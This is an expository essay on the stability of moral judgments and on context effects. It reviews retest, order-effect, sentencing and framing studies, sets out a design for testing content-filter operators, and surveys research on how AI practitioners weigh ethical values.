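Inattention explains less, because careless people should also change their answers to easy pairs, and that rarely happened. On the hard pairs in the earlier study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the others. The program also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks can't account for much. But both teams excluded sessions with failed attention checks, which removed some of the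 least attentive answers. In the larger study, people whose answers and rules were both unstable also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable rules, so haste may matter for some.

In the larger study, people with stable answers relied more on their most important feature with each session, which is some evidence that they were simplifying their judgments. They may have been working out what they thought, or grown bored and looked for a shortcut. Tiredness seems less likely because they had nearly two days between sessions. A researcher could test for boredom by offering a bonus for careful answers in a later session and checking whether people gave the neglected features more weight again.

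The people who were unstable on both measures showed large shifts in the importance of different features. But the measure of these shifts adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise, and noise alone would raise it. We therefore can't tell from it whether these people adopted new values.

The best test of reflection comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save five people by causing the death of one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do this in six such dilemmas, then rate the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of participants switched sides of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. If everyone were equally consistent, a 14% reversal rate would mean that each person gives their usual answer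 about 92% of the time. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't just small shifts around the midpoint.

After another week, 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time. People who had changed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, whereas judgments changed for good reasons should have lasted. About 16% of participants reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so some may have reflected without reporting it, but reflection is unlikely to explain most of the reversals.

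Some changes are systematic rather than random. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, participants answered faster in the second session and rated sacrificing someone as less acceptable overall. Random changes would have moved ratings in both directions, so answering such questions once may affect how people answer them again.

Asking about general principles instead of specific cases may not produce more stable answers. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as stable as judgments of sacrificial dilemmas.

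### Retests of professionals

Nearly all these participants were students or members of the public who had never allocated a kidney. Doctors might answer more consistently because they have seen many similar cases. Existing retests of professionals suggest that they change their answers too, although most of these tests concern medical or legal judgments rather than ethical ones.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points in 13% of the repeats. In *A computed tomography based survey study*, doctors decided three times whether to operate on the same pelvic fractures. Their agreement with themselves, corrected for chance, was 0.58 for experienced doctors and 0.51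 for inexperienced ones.

Decisions about bail are closer to ethics, because they weigh a defendant's freedom against the risk to others. The English bail study included seven pairs of cases that were identical except for the name. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, more than two-thirds of the magistrates decided at least one pair inconsistently, and experience made no difference. If every magistrate had the same chance of changing each decision, that chance would be about 15%, close to the reversal rate for sacrificial dilemmas. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, also found that the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions, so confidence is a poor guide to which decisions people will repeat.

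Professionals' judgments match their own past decisions more closely than they match their colleagues' decisions. In *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes*, obstetricians read vignettes of emergencies, some of which they had managed themselves. Their answers closely matched the recorded care in 72% of their own cases but only 42% of their colleagues' cases. They may have remembered some of their own cases, which would inflate the first figure.

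None of these studies fitted ethical weights to the same professionals on two dates, so they don't show whether a person's weights stay the same. A hospital would need to know that before installing Ames's rule. Ashton (2000) reviewed retests of professional judgment and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

### What to do when recording a policy

Anyone who records a person's policy should repeat some of the cases. The repeated cases should resemble the ones the software will handle, because the same person can give the same answer 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86% of the time on hard ones. A few repeats won't measure the rate of change precisely. If Ames judges 20 cases twice and changes four answers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 6% to 44%.

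The repeats also show how accurate any model could be. If *A* is the share of cases in which Ames gives the same answer on two occasions, and Ames is equally consistent on every case, the best possible model will correctly predict

(1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2

of Ames's answers. When *A* is 82%, this ceiling is 90%. It will be lower if Ames is steadier on some cases than others. A model with 88% accuracy would then have little left to learn from the features, and a developer who promised 95% would be promising to predict Ames's wavering. Published accuracy figures should come with this ceiling.

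People judge close calls least consistently, which limits how accurately a model can predict their answers. If researchers favour these cases because they are the most informative, it makes sense to ask about each one more than once.

Finally, the researcher should test the rule again months later, since the kidney studies covered only about two weeks. The new session should repeat some cases within the hour and also include cases from the first session. If Ames changes 15% of answers within an hour and 15% after six months, there is no sign that the rule has changed. If Ames changes 30% after six months, the researcher can fit a new rule to some of the new answers and test both rules on the rest. If the new rule predicts clearly better, Ames's priorities have changed, but the test can't determine which version the assistant ought to follow. If both rules predict badly, Ames has probably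 become less consistent, and updating the weights won't help.

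## How can a stable value be told from an effect of context?

Suppose Brandt gives urgency more weight on Friday than on Monday. If the department was full on Friday, Brandt might explain that urgency should count for more when everybody has to wait longer. Brandt then has one policy for both days, which includes a feature the researcher left out. But if the only difference was the order in which the researcher showed the patients, Brandt has no such explanation and probably wouldn't want the triage assistant to copy the change. Psychologists call a change in judgment caused by something outside the case a *context effect*. Both kinds of change appear in a regression as a different weight on urgency.

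### When a reason's weight depends on the case

Some philosophers think the weight of a moral feature ought to change with context. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, holds that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Someone who has borrowed a book normally has a reason to return it to the lender. Dancy argues that if the lender turns out to have stolen it from a library, that reason disappears rather than being outweighed. On this view, nobody should expect a sensible person to give each feature a fixed weight.

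Generalists disagree. W. D. Ross held that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, although other duties may outweigh it. A generalist can also say that the example misdescribes the reason, which was always to return property to its owner and applies in full to the library's book. Dancy would answer that such repairs never end, because some new case will always require another condition. Brad Hooker has objected to particularism on practical grounds, arguing that people couldn't rely on someone whose reasons might change their force in any new case.

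A study of American judges shows how hard it can be to tell which side a set of judgments supports. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), federal judges sentenced the offenders in 16 imaginary cases of bank robbery and fraud. Accomplices got an average of 5.6 years in prison if they pleaded guilty and 6.7 if they were convicted at trial. Principal offenders got slightly longer sentences after a guilty plea, 8.0 years against 7.6 after a trial. A particularist could take this as evidence that a guilty plea can be a reason for a shorter sentence in one context and a longer one in another.

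However, the results have another possible explanation, because the 16 cases covered only some of the possible combinations. Every accomplice who pleaded guilty, and every principal convicted at trial, was either a robber with no criminal record or a fraudster with a long one. All the other cases involved robbers with long records or fraudsters with none. The same averages would therefore result if a guilty plea always had the same small effect and a long record added about 4.3 years for robbery but only 2.8 for fraud. No analysis of these 16 cases can separate the two explanations.

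Researchers can record somebody's policy without settling the philosophical dispute. If Ames holds blame against patients only when they aren't urgent, researchers can describe that as an interaction between blame and urgency. But they still need a way to decide which changes in weight belong to the policy, and the experiments on order effects suggest one.

### Order effects in professional philosophers

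In the *trolley problem*, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, someone can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of cases like these and found that order affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch equally harshly, while those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still condemn Push.

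The order also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the researchers also ordered a second pair of cases to shift opinion the same way, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel concluded that many philosophers had chosen a principle to justify judgments they had already made.

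Jeremy Pierce, a particularist, objected in the comments that looking for the principle behind one's judgments of cases is the right way to do ethics, and that Schwitzgebel was treating it as a fallacy. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may well be true, but that the philosophers' judgments had depended on a factor they themselves wouldn't endorse. His reply contains a usable criterion, which is that a change in weight belongs to a person's policy if the person, once told its cause, would accept that cause as a reason.

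In a larger experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to eliminate the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, who rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The researchers told half the participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, and those who claimed expertise on the trolley problem.

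The effect on principles didn't replicate. In the later study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, and 62% after seeing it second. So there is good evidence that order can change judgments of cases, but much weaker evidence that it changes which principles people endorse.

Some judgments also shift more than others. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that only judgments of normally acceptable actions shift, and only straight after a case whose action people found unacceptable. The average ratings in the larger experiment, which combine philosophers and non-philosophers, roughly fit this. Ratings of Switch shifted by a full point and ratings of Push by only 0.3, although under the theory Push should not have shifted at all. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by shuffling the cases separately for each person, so that no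 case always follows the same one.

### Wording, range and role

The same experiment tested the effect of wording. Participants read about a disaster that would kill, for example, 800 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 for certain, or one with a 1 in 4 chance of saving everybody and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die instead. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers took the gamble when the description was about deaths, compared with 32% and 43% when it was about people saved.

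This may not be a pure error. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because the wording influenced participants less on the second problem, when they had just seen the opposite description.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) tested five such effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier could make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The philosophers showed no significant difference. However, their answers did shift on a version of the disaster problem,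 and overall they weren't significantly less susceptible than laypeople. In a later discussion, a reader suggested that "killed" hints at a bad intention, which often matters morally. Wiegmann accepted that people might be using a good rule of thumb in a case where it misleads them.

The other cases in a study also affect how a person rates each one. According to the psychologist Allen Parducci, a rating is a compromise between a case's position in the range of cases and its rank among them. Suppose Ames rates a patient whose urgency is 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, among patients who cover the whole scale. By range, the patient belongs at 56 out of 100. By rank, the patient belongs at 80 in a mild group, where 80% of the others are less urgent, and at 20 in a severe group, where only 20% are. If Ames gives range and rank equal weight, as people roughly do in experiments, the same patient gets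 68 in the mild group and 38 in the severe one. This may be proper for a queue, since priority depends on who else is waiting. But a researcher who compared Ames's ratings of a mild group with Brandt's ratings of a severe one would mistake the effect of the groups for a disagreement between Ames and Brandt.

The units in which people give a judgment can affect that judgment. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie report that trial judges imposed shorter sentences when they set them in months rather than years.

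The evidence for an effect of role is weaker. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers judged an action differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Non-philosophers showed a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction. Horvath and Wiegmann tested for this effect, found it in neither group, and think it probably doesn't exist. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of research on irrelevant influences, finds some evidence for them, but it isn't strong. The effects of order and of the disaster wording are better established than most.

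Time to think affects judgments, but this effect is harder to call an error. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, 39% of the participants who were made to wait before answering rated the two trolley cases as equally bad, compared with 54% of the others. Those who waited may have noticed a real difference between the cases, or persuaded themselves that there was one. Either way, a policy recorded from hurried answers may differ from one recorded from slow answers, and an emergency doctor needs both quick and slow judgment.

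An employer's instructions are the hardest to classify. In the intensive-care simulation, participants dropped considerations that the guidelines prohibited. A doctor might do that out of respect for a fair procedure, which is a moral reason, or out of fear of a complaint. Both motives would produce the same answers, so the researcher has to ask doctors why they followed the guidelines.

### Does the question uncover a preference or create one?

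All this assumes that Ames has a policy that context can distort. In a 1991 paper subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme positions. In the first, people already have a view on almost anything a researcher could ask about, so the researcher only has to ask clearly. In the second, people have firm views on only a few basic matters and must work out the rest when asked.

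Paul Slovic has argued that people often construct their preferences while answering. The classic evidence comes from his work with Sarah Lichtenstein on gambles. Many people choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a big prize, yet ask a higher price to sell the second. Anyone with a settled preference should favour the same gamble when choosing and when pricing. If ethical judgments work like this, a rating task and a choice task may give Ames two different policies, neither of which is the real one.

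The judges in the sentencing study seem to have had more settled values. After the 16 cases, Clancy and colleagues asked them directly how much each feature should affect a sentence. Their answers correlated strongly with the weights implied by their sentences, with some correlations above 0.9. The judges may have been trying to be consistent, since both tasks took place in one interview. But they had also sentenced many real offenders, and Fischhoff's middle ground, that people have settled views on what they know well, would explain the result. The philosophers don't fit this explanation, because they knew the trolley problem well and the order of presentation still affected their judgments.

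A view between the two is that each answer is a sample from a range of answers the person might have given. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler concluded this from experiments in which people guessed a fact twice, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that the average of the two guesses was usually more accurate than either one. The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's opinion would bring, or a third if the guesses were three weeks apart. If moral judgments are samples too, Ames does have a policy, but any one answer reflects it imperfectly and the context affects which answers are likely.

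Averaging helps with the airport question because there is a true answer and the errors around it partly cancel. It is riskier with values, because somebody who favours the sickest patients in one context and those with most to gain in another may not recognise the halfway rule as their own. A researcher who accepts Slovic's view will stop looking for a neutral way to ask, and will instead ask in several ways and let the person see where the answers conflict. Asking in several ways is sensible even if Slovic is wrong, because only varied questions can show that the answers don't depend on how the question is asked.

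### Imagined choices and real ones

People answer all vignettes in a context where their choice has no real consequences. Hypothetical bias, the gap between imagined and real choices, seems to be larger for moral choices. *Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter that found a significant bias for a moral public good but none for a morally neutral private one. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter's explanation is that people like to think well of themselves, and being generous with imaginary money costs them nothing.

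One proposed remedy for hypothetical bias is to explain it to people before they begin and ask them to choose as if the consequences were real. A short script that does this is known as *cheap talk*. Smeele and colleagues tested such a script on 651 Dutch adults, who each made ten choices between organ transplantation policies. The policies differed in the number of patients who would die on the waiting list, the quality of life after a transplant, and the increase in everyone's monthly health-insurance premium. One group saw no script, another saw the script, and a third saw the script and then answered a question about it.

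People who saw no script were willing to pay €3.72 a month for every 100 deaths avoided. The script lowered this by €0.93 (about a quarter), and the script with the question lowered it by €1.33 (about a third). Willingness to pay for better quality of life, €21.09 a month, hardly changed. This suggests that the script did more than remind people about money. If it had only made each euro matter more, both amounts should have fallen by the same percentage, but a fall of a quarter in the amount for quality of life lies just outside the study's margin of error.

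The script also affected how people responded to taboo trade-offs, in which a policy saves money but leads to more deaths or a lower quality of life. Without the script, religious participants would pay €6.69 a month more than non-religious ones to avoid such a policy, but this difference disappeared when the script was used.

The script changed people's answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it brought out their true values, because nobody actually paid anything and so there was no real behaviour to compare either set of answers with. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the script could have encouraged a particular way of thinking. Telling participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay is a fairly strong hint to say less.

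Comparisons of hypothetical choices with real decisions have had mixed results. In the Groningen study of newborns, parents' wishes seemed to count for more on the ward than in the experiment. Clancy and colleagues compared their judges' hypothetical sentences with an analysis of actual federal sentences. For bank robbery, criminal record, age, role in the crime, and plea had the same order of influence in both. For fraud, criminal record again came first, but age dropped from second place to fourth. The vignettes therefore captured which features mattered most, though rankings can't show whether the weights were the right size. In the discussion of the shark experiment, Wiegmann pointed to work by Kathryn Francis in which people were more willing to sacrifice someone in virtual reality than on paper, so imagined choices don't always err in the same direction.

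### How much judges differ, and in what way

Researchers divide the variance in judgments to find out how much comes from the person and how much from the moment. *Noise* does this with the sentencing study. Clancy and colleagues interviewed 264 judges and based the analysis on 208 of them, so the data form a table with 208 rows for the judges, 16 columns for the cases, and 3,328 sentences in all. Differences between columns reflect the cases, while differences within a column are disagreements about the same case and have several sources.

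Some judges are harsher than others across the board, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call *level noise*. Some are harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters, or the reverse, which is *pattern noise*. And a judge might have set a different sentence on another day, which is *occasion noise*. If level noise and pattern noise are standard deviations, and pattern noise includes whatever the occasion contributed, then

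(disagreement about a case)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)².

But the book's figures don't match those in the original article. Clancy and colleagues published the sums of squares, and dividing each by the 3,328 sentences gives the variance from that source.

| Source of disagreement | *Noise* | Calculated from Clancy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreement about the same case | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
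| Level noise | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| Pattern noise, including occasion noise | about 2.4 years | 3.4 years |

The book's total is the same as the original figure for pattern noise alone, which may explain the discrepancy. It affects two of the book's claims. *Noise* puts the average difference between two judges' sentences for the same offender at 3.8 years, but the same method gives 4.9 years with the original figures, where the average sentence is 7 years. The book also describes level and pattern noise as about equal, but pattern noise makes up 61% of the variance within cases in the original data. Slides published by the National Academies, which use the same three categories, also describe pattern noise as the largest.

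Pattern noise is the part of the variance that a weighted sum can describe, because it includes differences in weights. It accounted for 34% of all the variance in prison terms. Differences in how judges weighed six features (the type of crime, criminal record, money involved, age, role and plea) accounted for 22.8 of those 34 points, but some of that must be chance. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent comparisons, and pure noise would spread evenly over them. The six features use six comparisons, and the other nine share the remaining 11.2 points, or about 1.2 each. If those nine contain only noise, about 7.5 of the 22.8 points are noise too, which leaves about 15 points for real differences in weights. Most of these concern the type of crime, meaning that the judges disagreed about how much worse robbery is than fraud. The judges' weights for a guilty plea differed no more than expected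 by chance.

The study can't show how much of this would last, because no judge sentenced the same offender twice. A judge in a bad mood throughout the 90-minute interview would look like a severe judge. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein assume that occasion noise was small because the judges were experienced and must have had settled ideas, but retests of other professionals give reason to doubt this.

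They also suspect that judges differ even more in real courtrooms, where they have more information to disagree about. Anderson, Kling and Stith give some reason to question this, at least for level noise. They compared real sentences given by judges with similar caseloads in 1986–87, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by 4.9 months, or about 17%. In the hypothetical cases, the difference was around 40%. The comparison is rough because Clancy and colleagues deliberately used extreme cases, but a study that does so may exaggerate how much people differ on ordinary ones.

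For a defendant, all these differences are noise, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be available. But someone recording individual policies wants to capture differences in level and pattern, as long as they last. Clancy and colleagues found that about 40% of the variation in judges' average prison terms was associated with their attitudes, political views and region. For instance, judges who thought it important to keep offenders off the streets, which is a value, set longer terms. A recording should leave out the effects of the day and the context, and researchers have to vary the context on purpose to separate these effects from stable values.

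### Two doctors, two contexts

Suppose Ames and Brandt rate the same four kinds of patient twice. Before the second session, they read a memo warning that inspectors will review every death in the waiting room. The ratings below are invented and leave out random variation to make the pattern easier to see.

| Urgency | Benefit | Ames before | Ames after | Brandt before | Brandt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
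| High | Large | 83 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
| High | Small | 69 | 61 | 55 | 67 |
| Low | Large | 41 | 33 | 55 | 43 |
| Low | Small | 27 | 19 | 27 | 27 |

Ames changed every rating and Brandt changed only half of them. Ames's average fell from 55 to 47, while Brandt's stayed at 55. By either measure, Ames looks less stable.

Ames's weights stayed the same, at 21 for urgency and 7 for benefit. The memo made Ames rate every patient 8 points lower, which doesn't change their order. But Brandt's weight for urgency rose from 14 to 20, and the weight for benefit fell from 14 to 8. Brandt used to rate an urgent patient with little to gain the same as a less urgent one with much to gain, and now rates the urgent patient 24 points higher.

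Statisticians would say that Ames shows a *person-by-context* effect and Brandt a change in *feature weights* by context. The weight for urgency rose by an average of 3 points across the two doctors. Ames's change was 3 points below that average and Brandt's was 3 points above it, and these differences from the average are the *person-by-feature-by-context* term. If the memo had changed both doctors' weights equally, the term would be zero, and the hospital could apply one correction to everybody. Because the term isn't zero, the hospital has to check each doctor.

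Brandt's case also shows the need to look for context effects in hard cases. The memo had no effect for patients who were high or low on both features, so a study with only those easy cases would have missed its influence.

We can't tell from the numbers whether Brandt made a mistake. Brandt may say the memo was a useful reminder that the hospital is responsible for people it keeps waiting, or may be embarrassed to have been thinking about inspectors.

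### A test for the operators of a content filter

The same approach works for any group of operators. For example, a company's staff might set up a content filter, which blocks or allows posts on a website. The company wants to know whether their judgments reflect their own values or the latest message from management.

The cases are invented posts that vary in five yes-or-no features: whether the post is likely to lead to harm, whether its target is a private person, whether it informs the public about something important, whether it is deliberately cruel, and whether it will reach many people. Using all 32 combinations avoids the ambiguity in the sentencing study, where one interaction was indistinguishable from another. Operators rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the filter should block each post.

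The two contexts are short notes shown at the start of a session. One describes the task neutrally, and the other adds that complaints about wrongly blocked posts have gone up. Neither gives information about a particular post.

Each operator completes four sessions on different days. Half of them see the neutral note in the first and last sessions and the complaints note in the middle two, and the other half see the opposite. This way, practice and boredom don't favour either context. All 32 posts appear in every session, in a new random order and with small changes of wording to make them harder to recognise. Six of them appear twice in the same session.

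The model for one operator is

rating = severity + *c* × (change in severity) + Σ [weight + *c* × (change in weight)] × feature + scatter,

where *c* is 0 under the neutral note and 1 under the complaints note, each feature is +1 or −1, and Σ adds up the five features. Each part of the variation then has its own source in the data.

| What the company wants to know | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
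| How strict the operator is overall | The operator's average rating |
| The operator's stable pattern | Weights that are similar in all four sessions |
| Whether the note changes strictness | The difference in average rating between contexts |
| Whether the note changes priorities | The difference in weights between contexts |
| How much the operator varies within a session | The six repeated posts |
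| How much the operator drifts from day to day | Two sessions with the same note |

The last row is easy to forget, but it matters because people's rules differ somewhat between sessions even when nothing has changed. A difference between one neutral session and one complaints session is therefore weak evidence that the note had an effect. The company should attribute a change in weights to the note only if it is clearly larger than the change between sessions with the same note.

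If an operator's ratings scatter by about 10 points around their own rule, the margin of error for a change in one weight is about 3.5 points either way. The company could therefore detect a change as large as Brandt's in a single operator, but not a change of 2 points. The test for the whole group is more sensitive. With 40 operators and little day-to-day drift, the company could detect that the note affects people differently even if their changes in weight had a standard deviation of only 2 points. It might then know that some operators respond to the note, but not which ones.

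When an operator's weights change, the company should explain what the notes said and show the operator a few pairs of posts that the two sets of weights would rank differently. If the operator answers that a rise in complaints is a good reason to tolerate more cruelty when the public interest is at stake, the number of complaints belongs in that operator's rule as a feature. An operator who rejects the notes' influence can choose which set of weights to keep. If an operator can't choose, or chooses differently when asked again, the filter has no settled policy to copy for those posts and should send them to a person.

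## How do the people who build and operate AI differ in their ethical judgments?

A company that ran the content-filter test would learn how each of its operators weighs harm, cruelty and the public interest, and which of those weights stay stable over time. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a separate decision policy to each member of a group of AI developers, data labellers or operators of an AI system.

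A few studies come close to answering this question. Chandak and colleagues estimated weights for individual physicians, but from clinical dilemmas that didn't involve AI. DARPA planned to measure individual decision-makers for its triage programme, but on broad attributes rather than weights on case features. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) ran a separate regression for each of 1,099 people to estimate how much seven ethical principles affect their approval of an AI system, but these people were members of the German public. On average, accountability had 19% of the total weight, limits on machine autonomy had 7%, and the other five principles each had between 13% and 15%. Averages this even could hide several groups that each care about one principle.

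Research on the people who build and operate AI mostly uses designs that reveal less.

| Design | What each participant does | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of values | Picks or rates abstract values such as privacy | What groups say matters to them |
| Single-vignette experiment | Judges one version of a case, once | How a situation or an instruction shifts the average answer |
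| Interview | Describes dilemmas and gives reasons | Which reasons exist, but not how much they weigh |
| Design that estimates weights | Judges many cases with varied features | The group's weights, and each person's if there are enough cases |

For each result, we need to ask whether people answered differently because of individual differences, their occupations, or the situations the researchers put them in.

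### What practitioners say matters

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 crowdworkers (who do small online jobs such as labelling training data) and 175 AI practitioners. Excluding anyone who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140 respectively. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may care more about the subject than other practitioners do.

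Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When participants rated seven of the values for a particular system, such as one that predicts who will repay a loan, practitioners gave lower ratings on average. Finally, participants said which of two conflicting values developers should put first. The representative sample was almost evenly divided between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness.

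Some of these differences come from who works in the occupation rather than from the occupation itself. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 27% of the difference in how the groups evaluated fairness. The practitioner sample also had fewer women and Black respondents, who tended to rate the values as more important, and this explains about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. In a regression that controlled for such characteristics, the practitioners' preference for fairness over performance was not statistically significant.

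Being a practitioner shifted answers towards fairness, but moving from the bank's loan system to a clinic's diagnostic system shifted them towards performance by about four times as much. A developer who puts fairness first at a bank may well put performance first at a clinic, so a single ranking of values would misdescribe that developer in one of the two jobs.

Rankings also don't show what people mean by each value. Ames and Brandt both said they wanted a fair queue but ordered it differently. Jakesch and colleagues gave everyone a definition of each value but acknowledge that they didn't study how the groups interpreted the values.

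Later research has filled some of the survey's gaps. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) criticises the survey for recording people's responses without their reasoning, and uses interviews in which practitioners who work on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) discuss dilemmas. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) reports that many practitioners felt highly responsible for the ethical implications of what they build. They were lukewarm about their employers' ethics training, and more of them gave it the lowest rating than the highest. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) replaced ratings with a choice experiment, in which 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States chose between AI systems with different traits. Such an experiment measures trade-offs better than ratings do, but the participants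 were potential users of AI, not its builders.

### Does a code of ethics change developers' decisions?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 vignettes, or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to responses on any vignette, for students or professionals.

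The comparison group had also just read about strong ethical standards, so this null result shows only that the code had no detectable effect beyond that of a general reminder to be ethical. The experiment was also fairly small, so it could have missed a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error for an evenly split vignette is about 19 percentage points either way.

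There is little sign that the code of ethics had an effect, though, in the vignette based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company had programmed cars to pollute less during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

In response to the same vignette, 40% of the professionals were willing to write the software, compared with 19% of the students. Much of this gap may be due to whether people had the Volkswagen scandal in mind, rather than to their occupation. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them was willing to write the software. Only one professional mentioned it. Among the students who didn't mention it, 27% were willing, which reduces the gap from 21 percentage points to 13, small enough that it could be due to chance.

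People in the same occupation also disagreed with each other. In a vignette about honesty to a customer, the 105 professionals split 52 to 44, with nine unsure, but 88 of them would stay late at the office rather than take company data home on a personal drive. A statement about "the values of software developers" would therefore be reasonable when describing how they handle company data, but meaningless when describing their honesty to the customer.

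Interviews suggest one reason the code had so little effect. *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (Griffin, Green and Welie, 2024) reports interviews with 40 developers from several continents. Twenty-seven said that at some point in the previous five years they had been unsure of the ethical thing to do when working with data or a model. Asked where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 named colleagues and 11 named managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go. One would have asked the community affected by the system, and nobody mentioned a code of ethics.

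People in different jobs faced different dilemmas. A robotics researcher worried that the research would eventually put people in the researcher's own community out of work. A developer had seen the advice on race data change from collecting it only if the product needed it to collecting it to check that the product worked equally well for everyone.

The developers also talked about where their ethics comes from, and many mentioned personal aims, such as helping people or advancing science. When the interviewer asked whether their occupation has a higher purpose, as medicine has health, the most common answer, from ten people, was that it depends on the industry. On this view, a developer would aim for health in a hospital and justice in a law firm. If they are right, an employer's industry may predict a developer's priorities better than the job title does. But this evidence is self-reported,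 and nobody followed these developers from one job to the next.

### Messages about responsibility, and ethics teaching

Reading a short text about who is responsible for preventing AI bias can change what programmers say they will do about it. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) gave each of 263 programmers in the United States one of two texts. One said that leading experts agree that programmers share this responsibility. The other said that experts consider it a job for specialised teams, governments and companies. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.36 among those who read the first text and 4.72 among those who read the second.

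The effect depended on the person. The researchers also measured *social dominance orientation*, in this case how strongly someone opposes efforts to make groups more equal, and split the programmers into two groups at the median score.

| Programmers | After "not your responsibility" | After "your responsibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Less opposed to equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |
| More opposed to equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |

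The message narrowed the gap between the two kinds of programmer from 1.90 points to 0.68. A researcher who used only the second message would have concluded that programmers' attitudes to equality matter much less than they do after the first. The size of this difference between people depends on the situation, as it does with Brandt's response to the memo about inspectors.

One reason for caution is that the "more opposed" group started just above 2.5 on the 7-point scale, so it includes people who favour equality, only less strongly than the others. Everyone answered the equality questions after reading the text, which could have influenced those answers too. More importantly, the study measured intentions, not design choices. People can easily say they will address bias after reading that all the experts consider it their responsibility, but would find it harder to spend a week on it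 when a product is late.

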